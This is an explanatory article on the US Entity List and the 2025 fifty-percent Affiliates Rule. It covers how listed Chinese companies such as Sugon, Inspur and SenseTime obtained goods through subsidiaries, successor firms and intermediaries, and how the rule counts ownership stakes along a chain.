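# Subsidiary evasion and the US fifty-percent rule for export blacklists

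## What a US export blacklist does, and why subsidiaries fell outside it

The Entity List is a US government blacklist of foreign companies, research institutes and individuals. Nobody may send them controlled goods without a licence, which the government usually refuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, publishes and enforces the list. For years an entry applied only to the company it named, so that company's subsidiaries could keep buying. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to every foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was originally due to end on November 9, 2026, but now runs to January 10, 2027. While it lasts, an entry again applies only to the company it names.

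Suppose a Chinese server maker on the list orders a hundred network switches from a distributor in California. The distributor needs a licence to ship them and will almost certainly not get one. Then a separately incorporated subsidiary, which the server maker wholly owns and BIS has never listed, places the same order for its own data centre. If other Chinese buyers can get that model without a licence, the distributor is allowed to ship the switches to the subsidiary.

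### Which goods the rules cover

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, only an item "subject to the EAR" can need a BIS licence. Within the regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines that phrase broadly. It covers everything physically in the United States, including goods in transit to other countries, and anything of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. For certain sensitive items, any amount of controlled US content is enough. The rules also apply after the first sale. Sending a US-made server from Singapore to China is a re-export, and passing it from one Chinese company to another is a transfer within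 the country. Either can need its own licence.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence. An American-made desk lamp is subject to the EAR, for example, but an exporter can send it to nearly any ordinary customer in China without a licence. If one of those customers is listed, the exporter needs a licence to send the lamp to that customer, but not to the others.

Some foreign products are subject to the EAR although they contain no American parts. The foreign direct product rule covers an item made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of such technology, if the sale also meets a condition about the destination or buyer. Chip factories outside the United States rely heavily on American tools and design software, so the rule can cover many foreign-made chips. BIS applied it to Huawei, the Chinese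 telecoms company, in May 2020, and *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) tightened it that August. Since then the rule has covered a foreign-made chip when the seller knows that it will go into a part or equipment that Huawei makes, buys or orders, or when a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal. The Commerce Department said it aimed to restrict such chips as much as comparable American ones.

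BIS uses a footnote to mark the entries to which this treatment applies. For foreign-made goods, US jurisdiction can therefore depend on which company in a corporate group places the order. The same Taiwanese chip can fall under US jurisdiction when a footnoted parent orders it and outside when an unlisted subsidiary does, unless the chip is bound for the parent's equipment or another version of the rule covers it.

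### What a listing does to a buyer

Each entry on the Entity List sets out which goods need a licence and how officials will judge applications. Many entries cover every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even ordinary goods such as desk lamps. The requirement applies whenever the listed party is the purchaser, the end-user or an intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder. Exporters can almost never use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a licence.

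An exporter can still apply for a licence. The most common review policy, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), is a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule*, by the law firm Wiley, treats that as an effective export ban in most cases. In a 2023 report, which Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS* summarises, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee objected that the agencies apply the presumption subjectively, and wanted BIS to define it as refusal in essentially every instance.

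An American company may still buy from a listed party, and a bank may wire it money, so long as the payment has no connection to an unlawful export. BIS also keeps a Military End-User List, which names companies tied to foreign armed forces and requires a licence for a narrower range of goods. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs a much stricter list, the Specially Designated Nationals list, which freezes the property of those on it and bars US persons from almost any dealing with them.

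### How a name gets on the Entity List

BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to nuclear and other weapons programmes. It later widened the grounds for listing to cover companies under certain State Department sanctions. BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) then extended them to anyone acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS explained that some troublesome buyers had fitted none of the existing grounds, so it had used one-off orders to deal with them.

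BIS still applies the standard it adopted in 2008, which requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in such activities. The conduct need not break any American law or involve American goods. The company also gets no hearing before it is listed. Commenters on the 2008 rule asked for one, but BIS declined, pointing to the listed party's right to request removal afterwards.

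The End-User Review Committee decides who is on the list. Commerce chairs it, State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member agency can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all agree to wait. Adding an entry takes a majority, but removing or modifying one takes a unanimous vote, so a single agency can block a company's removal. An agency that loses a vote can appeal through two higher interagency boards and then to the President. The supplement also requires the committee to review the list regularly and consider whether to add any affiliates of listed parties, meaning companies tied to them by ownership.

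That last duty makes sense only because a listing did not already cover affiliates.

### Branches in, subsidiaries out

Under what BIS called the legally distinct standard, a listing covered the named company and anything legally part of it. It did not cover separately incorporated subsidiaries, parents or sister companies, regardless of ownership. For example, if a listed manufacturer in Shenzhen opened a branch sales office in Chengdu under another trade name, an exporter needed a licence to supply the office, because a branch has no legal existence apart from its company. If the manufacturer registered the office as a limited company instead, the listing did not cover it, even if the staff and stockroom were identical and the manufacturer held every share.

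Even under this standard, BIS warns in its FAQs that a subsidiary, or even an unrelated party, is probably violating the regulations if it acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed party in a deal the listed party could not lawfully make. Exporters who know they are selling to a listed party's affiliate should take extra care to ensure that the goods are not ultimately meant for the listed party and that the affiliate really is a separate company.

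A subsidiary that installs the equipment in its own building and runs it for its own account passes both checks, even though it may be doing the work for which BIS listed its parent. If the goods stay with the subsidiary, regulators have little to object to under the legally distinct standard unless investigators can show that it bought them on the parent's behalf. That is hard to establish when both companies are under common management.

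### Why the standard lasted

BIS gave some of its reasons when it answered public comments on the 2008 rule. One commenter wanted the text to make clear that only the named companies were covered, and BIS promised guidance. Another wanted parents and subsidiaries left alone where possible, since a listing could hurt legitimate businesses far removed from the conduct behind it. BIS replied that the committee should decide about each subordinate or affiliated company case by case, on the facts relevant to it. This fits fairly well with the listing standard, which requires the government to have specific facts before it restricts a company. Automatically restricting a subsidiary about which it has none would be hard to square with that standard.

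BIS also presented the targeted list as a way to limit disruption to trade. The old standard helped with this because an exporter could look a customer up. Matthew Borman, a former BIS official, estimated in mid-2025 that a 50 percent rule could add "several thousand parties" to those under restriction, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official* (2025). The additional companies would not need to be named on any list. Borman expected screening work to grow dramatically, but thought that the great majority of export cases do not involve such companies.

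Matthew Axelrod, who had led export enforcement at BIS, was not persuaded by the screening argument, because companies already have to look for subsidiaries under OFAC's sanctions rule. Axelrod raised two other concerns in Export Compliance Daily's *50% Rule Could Make Entity List Additions More Difficult* (2025). A foreign group may have one division that makes sensitive technology and another that makes harmless goods, and a listing that covers the whole group could cut off both. BIS had debated this internally for some time. Axelrod also thought that BIS might add fewer companies to the list if each listing covered more subsidiaries. The Pentagon, for instance, might rely on some part of a company that BIS wanted to list, and would have to check how the listing would affect its own contractors.

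The committee's procedure partly eases that second worry. Additions need only a majority, so the Pentagon could not block one alone. But it could appeal the decision all the way to the President, and an agency facing such an appeal may well drop a doubtful case. The legally distinct standard let the committee list the offending unit and leave out the useful one, which must have made agreement easier.

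### Listing subsidiaries one at a time

The drawback of this flexibility is clearest in the case of Huawei. BIS listed the company on May 16, 2019, together with 68 of its affiliates outside the United States. It added another 46 in August 2019 and 38 more, spread over 21 destinations, in August 2020, which brought the total to 153 entries. Many of these 38 were units of Huawei's cloud business in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and about a dozen other places from Brazil to Singapore. Any of the 38 that already existed in May 2019 had stayed off the list for fifteen months while their parent was on it.

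BIS added the 38 companies because it found reasonable cause to believe that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the restrictions of its own listing. It did not accuse any of them individually of wrongdoing. For the earlier batches, too, it had cited the risk posed by their relationship with Huawei. So by 2019 the committee was in practice treating a tie to a listed company as enough reason to list another. BIS had promised case-by-case review in 2008, but at least for this group, that review had been reduced to identifying the companies and publishing their names.

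BIS treated other groups similarly on a smaller scale. In 2023 it listed a few companies belonging to the server maker Inspur, and in March 2025 it listed several more. The law firm Troutman, commenting on the 2025 additions, observed that the list's limits had allowed "quite a bit of business" with such groups to continue through unlisted members. The House chairman's 2023 report had recommended that each listing cover the company's entire corporate network, or at least that BIS adopt OFAC's 50 percent test.

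BIS conceded most of this in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which created the Affiliates Rule. BIS's first objection to the legally distinct standard was that a listed party could set up a new foreign company and deceive exporters into supplying it. That was already illegal, as Axelrod had pointed out when describing the frustration of BIS's enforcement staff, but it was hard to detect, and the old standard relied on exporters to detect it. BIS also objected to its own workload, because it had to keep publishing rules to name affiliates it had missed, and each new company could require another rule.

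That routine put the government at a disadvantage. Registering a company can take a few days. Before the company can be listed, someone has to notice it and present facts to four or five departments, the departments have to vote, and the government has to publish a notice in the Federal Register. The parent is then free to register another company.

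## How a listed company buys through another company

Substitution means replacing a buyer that BIS has blocked with any other company that serves the same project. The replacement may be newly registered, or the listed company may already own it. Former managers of the listed company may also found one, or a trading firm with no visible connection may do the buying for a margin. The tie between the two companies largely determines what a supplier can find out before shipping, and whether the listed company holds any shares in the replacement that an ownership rule could count.

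The tie alone does not determine whether a purchase is lawful. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an unlisted subsidiary can lawfully buy unrestricted goods for itself, but it probably breaks the law if it acts as a front for its listed parent. Deception means misleading the supplier or the government, for instance by naming a false end-user. Smuggling means taking goods across a border without the licence they need. News coverage tends to call all of these "evasion" or "sidestepping".

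The benefit of buying through another company also depends on the product. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China as a whole, so a new company in Beijing needs a licence for them just as a listed one does. Weaker hardware may not need one. In July 2026 The Wire China, a business magazine, cited a 2023 estimate by analysts at Georgetown University that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China. Lawful substitution mostly involves goods of that kind, including ordinary processors, lower-end graphics chips, networking equipment and software.

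### Buying through an existing subsidiary

The Commerce Department added SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for facial recognition, to the Entity List in October 2019 under the name "Sense Time", along with more than 20 other parties. It cited the company's alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime said publicly that it was deeply disappointed and that it obeyed the law wherever it operated.

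In 2020, BIS revised the entry to name a registered company, Beijing Sensetime Technology Development, and kept "SenseTime" as an alias. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) described the change as a subtle narrowing, from SenseTime in general to one subsidiary. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* (2021) read the same words as apparently covering more of the group. SenseTime's lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, took the narrow view. Presumably they reasoned that a listing under the legally distinct standard applies to a legal person, which a brand name is not, so once BIS had named a registered company, "SenseTime" could be read as another name for that company.

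SenseTime therefore told investors, in the prospectus it filed in August 2021 for a share sale in Hong Kong, that the restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime and not to the rest of the group. It also said the blacklisting had not had "any material adverse impact" on the parent's business. The group's revenue rose 14 percent in 2020, to 3.45 billion yuan, or about $533 million. When Axios asked the Commerce Department about this, a spokesperson said that the government had blacklisted Beijing SenseTime based on the information available to it, and that officials continually review whether to add other parties. The spokesperson did not dispute the lawyers' reading. SenseTime told Axios that it had set up a programme to comply with US export controls, which according to the prospectus covered the whole group.

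An American supplier with an order from SenseTime's Shanghai company would therefore have found the brand name on the Entity List, but not the customer's registered name. It could lawfully ship unrestricted goods if it was satisfied that they would stay in Shanghai, which was hard for an outsider to judge. Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime considered material to its business. The surveillance news outlet IPVM noticed that the copyright notice on SenseTime's main website still named the Beijing company in July 2021, but named the Shanghai company by August 20, the day SenseTime filed its prospectus.

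None of this shows an illegal purchase. Neither Axios nor Bloomberg identified a specific American shipment to a sister company, so the case is better evidence of what the law allowed than of any actual trade. But the patent figures show a weakness in listing only one unit of a group. The listing kept American goods from the Beijing company but didn't stop it from sharing its inventions with colleagues in Shanghai, who could presumably use them on American equipment they had bought lawfully.

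The lawyers applied the same logic to a second blacklist a few months later. In December 2021 the Treasury named another wholly owned subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, as a Chinese military-industrial company, which bars Americans from trading its securities. According to SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021), Hughes Hubbard & Reed advised that the ban covered only the named company, which had no publicly traded securities. SenseTime still excluded American investors from the share sale. It has continued to raise money since, including by placing new shares worth about $412 million in April 2026, partly to expand its AI computing infrastructure, according to Slaughter and May (2026), the law firm that advised the placing bank.

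Unlisted subsidiaries can also be outside China. The server maker Inspur has one in California called Aivres. According to a 2026 Asia Times article, Aivres was still not on the list three years after BIS added its parent.

### The same company under another name

A company that changes its name remains the same legal person, so its listing still applies. An exporter that ships to it without a licence has supplied a listed party, even if screening software found no match for the new name. BIS publishes aliases to help exporters recognise such companies.

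Inspur is an example of a company with many names. BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 and added six of its subsidiaries in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The entry for one of the six, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, has eight aliases. One is IEIT Systems, which doesn't contain the word Inspur. Others include Wave Electronic Information Industry and Incumber Electronic Information Industry. Some of these are probably translations, since Inspur's Chinese name, Langchao, means "wave". The address varies too. The entry places the company at number 1036 on Inspur Road, on Wave Road and on Langchao Road, all in Jinan and very likely the same building. A clerk who compares an order form with the list letter by letter could miss the match even if no one had tried to hide it.

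Until March 25, 2025, this company was an unlisted subsidiary under every one of its names, and a supplier could sell it unrestricted goods for its own use. From that day, selling to it under any of those names without a license was a violation, except for shipments already on their way, which had until April 24 to arrive. After the 2023 listing, chip companies were trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries, according to Reuters reporting in Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units*. Reuters could not establish whether they had stopped. Nvidia declined to comment, and AMD and Inspur did not immediately respond.

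Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* said some of the newly listed subsidiaries had been used to bypass the sanctions on their parent. BIS said only that the six had acquired or tried to acquire American goods for supercomputer projects of the Chinese government or military. It did not say that those purchases had broken the rules in force at the time, and many of them may not have under the legally distinct standard.

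### A new company with the old managers

Nettrix, a Beijing server company, is the best-documented case of a replacement company. In June 2019 BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, for building machines that military organisations used. That December Qin Xiaoning, who had recently been a Sugon vice president and head of its systems products division, founded Nettrix. Asia Times found from public documents in 2024 that about 200 former Sugon employees went with her.

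By December 2022 Nettrix had partnerships with more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel, Nvidia and Broadcom. In 2023 it was the third-largest Chinese supplier of servers built around graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on. In March 2024 it opened a laboratory with 128 AI servers, which mainly used Intel processors and Nvidia chips.

A supplier that looked Nettrix up in those years would have found a young company that was on no US list and had never published its shareholders. Sugon told investors in February 2024 that it had business relations with Nettrix but no shareholding ties. The personal ties were much easier to find. The papers for Sugon's 2014 stock-market flotation listed Qin 19th among 321 core staff eligible for share options. She also belonged to an investment partnership with Sugon's president, Li Jun, and another senior executive, Nie Hua. The partnership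 held 12.86 percent of Hygon, a chip designer on the Entity List. A 2021 brochure for a Sugon server mentioned Nettrix.

The New York Times made the case widely known in August 2024. Swanson and Fu reported in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* that Chinese executives had "bypassed" the restrictions by creating a new company. According to Asia Times's summary of the newspaper's findings, all of Nettrix's top executives came from Sugon, the two companies still shared a complex in Kunshan, and Nettrix sold servers to several of the same organisations. Nettrix replied that it had not helped Sugon get round the sanctions and that its sales had broken no rules. It also denied belonging to the network of companies around the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body to which Sugon is tied. Sugon said it had laid off hundreds of employees after its listing,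 which may well explain where Nettrix found its staff.

Much of this was legal. American law did not stop Qin from leaving a listed company and starting a new one, or Intel from selling the new company ordinary processors without a licence, though Intel would have needed one if it had known the processors were going on to Sugon. The legality of Nettrix's own sales is less clear. The New York Times reported that Nettrix had sold servers with Intel and Nvidia chips to Chinese companies and institutions under US sanctions. Such a sale needed a licence if the server was subject to the EAR and the buyer was on the Entity List. But the Wire China investigation points out that a Chinese company can legally sell some Nvidia products, even to listed universities, if the products come from outside the United States, fall below certain performance thresholds and contain little controlled American content.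 Nobody can tell from the customer list which of Nettrix's sales were violations without knowing which models it sold.

BIS added Nettrix to the Entity List in March 2025, five years and three months after the company was founded. It cited Nettrix's involvement in China's exascale supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, and the "significant manufacturing capabilities" Nettrix had provided to Sugon. The government's evidence was strongest on these points. In the notice, BIS did not claim that Nettrix was a sham or had deceived a supplier, and it did not give the 2019 transfer of people as a reason.

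By then, another similar company may already have existed. Changkuai Computing, which The Wire China found among Nvidia's Chinese partners in July 2026, gives its founding year as 2023. The registration number on its website belongs to Hygon, whose largest shareholder is Sugon. Changkuai has applied for ten patents since August 2025, all naming the same three inventors. Those three names also appear together on patents from Sugon and from Nettrix. Changkuai and Nettrix advertise their servers in almost identical words. None of the four companies answered the magazine's questions.

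Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, since Chinese names often repeat, but together they are hard to explain by chance. They are evidence of shared people and designs, but they do not establish who owns Changkuai or whether it has bought any Nvidia chips. Nvidia told The Wire China that companies are free to join its partner network and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us".

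The Wire China found a similar pattern around Inspur. Xiamen Yuanchou, which trades as Rithmax, gave Chinese regulators telephone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use. At least 22 inventors on its patent applications have the same names as inventors at an Inspur subsidiary, and it sells four of its servers with Inspur's marketing text. Yet corporate records attribute all of its beneficial ownership to government funds in the city of Xiamen, so a supplier that checked only the shareholders would see no link to Inspur. Neither Rithmax nor Inspur responded to the magazine.

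Maginfra, another Nvidia partner, has a weaker link to Inspur. It was registered in February 2025 and belongs to the local government of Jinan. Almost the only connection is that an Inspur subsidiary has used an address in the same office complex. In November 2025 Maginfra signed a contract worth 1.1 billion yuan ($162 million) to supply computing equipment to an arm of a state bank. Reuters later reported that Maginfra had obtained a US licence for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that Washington now lets approved Chinese customers buy. If that report is right, Maginfra bought with the US government's permission, and an address in the same complex is no reason to call the purchase evasion.

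### A unit that changes owners

A listed company can also keep a business going by reducing its stake in it, either by selling some or all of its shares or by letting the business issue new shares to others. The factory, staff and suppliers may stay the same.

Sugon did this within weeks of its listing. In July 2019 it sold its entire 30 percent stake in Suma Information Industry, a server manufacturer, to a firm whose legal representative was Nie Hua. Nie was Qin's fellow investor in the Hygon partnership and had been a senior vice president at Sugon when it went public. Asia Times, which traced the sale, adds that Suma remained a unit of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. After the sale, a supplier who checked Suma's direct shareholders would no longer have found Sugon, and would have had to investigate who was behind the new shareholder to connect the two companies.

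The sale was legal, but the Entity List did not require it, because Suma was a separate company and Sugon's listing did not cover it. Sugon may have wanted to reassure cautious suppliers or to make a later listing of Suma less likely. If it had the second aim, it probably failed, because in March 2025 BIS listed a company called Suma Technology along with Nettrix, on the same grounds. It is not certain that this is the Suma of 2019 under a slightly different name. Reuters could not immediately reach the company for comment.

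Selling made more legal sense for Huawei, which sold its budget phone brand Honor in 2020 and its server business, xFusion, in 2021. The foreign direct product rule applied to chips bound for Huawei's equipment even when a separate subsidiary ordered them, but a business that has really left the group builds its own products. xFusion was among Nvidia's Chinese partners in July 2026. The Wire China put the Chinese state's beneficial ownership of xFusion at 41 percent and named the telecoms operator China Mobile as a major investor.

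A supplier to such a business would break the rules if it knew the goods were still going to the former parent. A sale on paper that left the seller in charge would raise the suspicion that the business was a front, which BIS has long warned exporters about. The hard cases are sales in which the money and shares really do change hands but the business keeps the same customers and does the same work.

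### An outside intermediary

The last kind of substitute is a reseller, trading company or freight forwarder with no ownership or management tie to the listed party. Most of these firms buy on other people's behalf as part of their ordinary business.

Chinese universities, for example, often buy computers from resellers through public tenders. The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with government procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply listed universities, companies or laboratories with ties to the military. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000. One of the winners was the Suzhou subsidiary of Amax, a California server company whose shares trade in Taiwan. Between 2023 and July 2026 it won contracts worth more than 7 million yuan, about $1 million, from four universities on the Entity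 List. The largest, for 3.25 million yuan, came from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which wanted servers with chips that matched Nvidia's specifications.

A manufacturer in such a chain may see only the reseller's name unless it asks where the goods are going. The contract does not prove a violation, because procurement records show who won but don't confirm what was delivered, and some Nvidia products may lawfully go to a listed university. An American representative of Amax said she could not answer questions about the contracts and referred the magazine to the company's China team, which did not reply. Another reseller, Shandong Yiran, had won military contracts but said that none had included Nvidia products and that its agreements with Nvidia barred it from selling them to blacklisted customers.

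Other intermediaries face criminal charges. In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced a case against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, whose alleged co-conspirators obtained Nvidia chips through straw purchases, buying in their own name for someone else. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. They allege that both men worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI company to evade the export controls. The charge against Yuan would be the same whoever owned his company. In a separate case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro's co-founder, Liaw, of routing the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not named Supermicro itself.

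The size of this trade is hard to establish. A vendor told Swanson and Fu about a single $103 million delivery of servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, sent from Hong Kong to mainland China in April 2024. He supported his account with photographs and a message from his supplier. Nvidia replied that it complied with the controls but could not track products after sale, and the reporters found no evidence that the banned chips on sale had come directly from the company. The sums in trade records are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of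 larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials. The vendor may have been exaggerating, but it seems more likely to me that customs data capture only a small part of the trade, because smugglers label shipments falsely.

Replacement companies are plentiful. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records to trace a network of 374 organisations connected to the military's purchases of these chips, including shell companies and commercial middlemen.

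BIS usually responds by listing the intermediary too. Its March 2025 additions included firms accused of selling to companies that supply Huawei and other listed parties. In November 2026 it added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the risk that they would divert advanced chips. One was a unit of the Chinese internet group Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*, and another was Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips. A project that loses its intermediaries can stop buying chips and rent computing power abroad instead.

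### Where majority ownership comes in

Of these arrangements, a 50 percent rule can address only the purchase through an existing subsidiary, which depends on majority ownership. Even then, the listed company has to be above the buyer in the ownership chain. Beijing SenseTime, the listed company in SenseTime's case, was not above the buyer and was itself a subsidiary. The rule would cover the companies it owned but not its parent or the sister companies that the parent held directly. To cover those, BIS would have had to list the company at the top.

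Ownership doesn't matter when a listed company changes its name, because the listing already covers it, or when it buys through an unconnected reseller, because the two have no shares in common. Nettrix is a more troubling case for an ownership rule. It took over Sugon's staff and some of its customers, but if Sugon told its investors the truth, Sugon owned none of it. According to the available records, Rithmax belongs to a city government.

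Selling a unit is the only method that a 50 percent rule makes more attractive. A listed company had little reason to sell a subsidiary while subsidiaries could buy freely, but under the rule, a parent that owns 60 percent of one has a reason to reduce its stake below 50 percent. Sugon owned only 30 percent of Suma, so Suma would not have counted as its affiliate under the rule even before the sale.

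## How the fifty-percent rule counts ownership

The Affiliates Rule covers a foreign company once listed parties together own at least half of it. If a listed parent cuts its stake in a subsidiary from 60 percent to exactly 50, the subsidiary is still covered. Cutting the stake to 49 percent takes the subsidiary out of the rule, unless the buyer of the other 11 percent is also on a list, in which case the two stakes still add up to 60 percent.

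Under the rule BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), a listing's restrictions extend to any foreign company "owned, directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate, 50 percent or more" by listed parties, or by unlisted companies that the rule already covers.

The listed parties are those on the Entity List, the Military End-User List, and part of OFAC's Specially Designated Nationals list. BIS already required export licences for people and companies sanctioned under certain OFAC programmes, but it had also applied the legally distinct standard to them. The Treasury could therefore freeze the property of a company that one of them half owned, while BIS did not require a licence to export to that company because of the ownership alone.

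### Adding stakes and passing the status down

In an example from BIS, companies A and B are on the Entity List and company C is not. A owns 35 percent of C, and B owns 15 percent. Together the stakes make exactly 50 percent, which is enough for the rule to cover C. The rule applies even if A and B are unrelated and did not coordinate their investments. It also applies regardless of who owns the other half of C, which could be a pension fund or a German manufacturer.

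C in turn owns 50 percent of D. A and B hold no shares in D themselves, but the rule covers D as well because C now counts as though it were listed. If D owned half of another foreign company, the rule would cover that one too. An exporter starts at the top of the chain and checks at each level whether companies that are listed or already covered own at least half of the next one.

This gives a different result from calculating each owner's share of the profits. A and B together are entitled to half of C's profits, and C to half of D's, so their combined economic share of D is 25 percent (17.5 percent for A and 7.5 percent for B). If D owned half of another company, their share of that company would be 12.5 percent, and the rule would still apply. But the rule does not cover a business if a listed company directly owns 49 percent of it and it has no other listed shareholder.

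Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) compares the method, which BIS took from OFAC, to a light switch because a company is either covered or not. It also gives a case in which a company is not covered although a listed owner has most of the economic interest. Suppose a listed parent owns 49 percent of a holding company. The holding company owns 60 percent of a server maker, and the parent owns the other 40 percent directly. The parent's economic share of the server maker is 40 percent plus 49 percent of 60, or about 69 percent. OFAC would still not treat the server maker as blocked, because the holding company is below the 50 percent threshold and its stake isn't counted. Only the parent's direct 40 percent is. If the parent bought another 1 percent of the holding company, the counted share of the server maker would rise from 40 percent to 100.

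BIS has not explicitly said that it would decide this case as OFAC does. Davis Polk infers that it would from BIS's statement that it was adopting the OFAC rule. The inference looks sound, because OFAC defines indirect ownership as ownership through companies in which blocked persons themselves hold at least 50 percent. Even so, few exporters would want to rely on it for a shipment when the customer was so clearly linked to a listed company, and BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign in any case.

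### Why the shares are not multiplied

BIS said it chose this test because exporters already knew OFAC's rule and because ownership is easier to measure than control. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) reports the second reason from the answers BIS published with the rule. Neither reason quite explains why a company in which listed parties hold a 25 percent economic interest should face the same restrictions as one they wholly own.

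BIS most likely counts this way because it uses half ownership as a stand-in for influence, which does not shrink in proportion to an owner's indirect stake along a chain. An owner with half the votes in C can usually block decisions it dislikes, and often has a large say in choosing the managers, who then vote C's shares in D. Also, if D hands a server to A, A has the whole server, however small its share of D's profits.

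Multiplying ownership percentages would also be easy to exploit. Two links of 70 percent each give an economic share of 49 percent, so a listed group could remove a subsidiary from coverage by placing it under another subsidiary and selling 30 percent of each. Both companies remain covered under the rule BIS chose. The drawback is that selling a few shares can end coverage of a company and everything below it if the sale takes the owner's stake below 50 percent.

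Kharon, a company that sells ownership data to exporters and banks, found such chains at Shanghai Suochen, a publicly traded Chinese developer of engineering software. BIS had recently listed Suochen and one direct subsidiary for developing software for customers in China's military industry. Kharon identified several unlisted companies two levels below the parent that had dealt with military organisations for years. Under the legally distinct standard, BIS would have to name each of them, but under the Affiliates Rule the parent's entry is enough as long as every ownership stake in the chain is at least 50 percent.

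### The strictest owner sets the terms

Listings differ in severity, so BIS also had to decide which restrictions a covered company inherits. In its example, exporters need a licence to send A any item subject to the EAR, and officials presume that they will refuse it. Exporters to B need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of goods controlled for their technical characteristics, and officials judge each application on its merits. C, the covered company, inherits A's stricter terms. An exporter could therefore send a desk lamp to B without a licence, but would need one to send the same lamp to C and would probably be refused.

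C would get A's terms even if A held the 15 percent and B the 35. BIS wrote that the breakdown of the percentages "does not matter". Troutman Pepper Locke's *Dissecting the Nuances of BIS's New Affiliates Rule* (2025) points out the odd result that a shareholder with a tiny stake can determine the restrictions for the whole company. This can happen even when the stake is not needed to reach the threshold. In Gibson Dunn's example, a sanctioned person owns 50 percent of a company and an Entity List party owns 10 percent. The sanctioned person's half is enough to bring the company under the rule, but if the Entity List party needs a licence to receive anything subject to the EAR, so does the company.

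The same logic removes favourable terms when a company's listed owners do not all have them. JSC Integral is on the Entity List but has a role in the International Space Station, so exporters can use a standing permission for certain government-related shipments to it. If Integral owned half of another company, exporters could use the same permission for that company. They could not use it if Integral shared that half with another listed party that had no such permission.

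BIS presumably reasons that goods sent to C could end up with any of its owners, so it is safest to assume they will reach the owner under the strictest restrictions. That assumption is easier to defend when that owner holds 35 percent than when it holds 1 percent and has no plausible way to obtain the goods. Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that companies in the 1 percent situation would have a good case for asking BIS to modify the restrictions.

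### Foreign-made goods and foreign offices

The Affiliates Rule also widens the foreign direct product rule. If an owner of a covered affiliate has a footnoted entry on the Entity List, the affiliate's orders meet the same buyer condition as the owner's orders. An unlisted subsidiary could no longer keep a Taiwanese chip outside US jurisdiction simply by ordering it in its parent's place.

Restrictions from different owners accumulate. In BIS's second example, one listed owner holds 35 percent of company G and carries the footnote for Russian and Belarusian military buyers. Another holds 15 percent and carries a different Entity List footnote. An exporter has to check a foreign-made product against both sets of criteria, and the product can need a licence if it meets either. A small shareholder with a footnote can thus make American law apply to a sale that would otherwise have no connection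 with it.

The rule would also spare BIS from having to name affiliates individually, as it had done for Huawei. According to Gibson Dunn, the rule covered all the remaining Huawei affiliates in which blacklisted companies held a majority stake, as well as many affiliates of the oil company China National Offshore Oil Corporation.

BIS also announced an extension unrelated to ownership shares. Previously, BIS said, a listing applied only in the country under which the company appeared, except for three entries with worldwide effect. Listings would now apply in every foreign country. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia would therefore be covered, because it is legally part of the company. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* pointed out that this change appeared in an explanatory table ahead of the regulations, and questioned whether it was in the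 regulations themselves.

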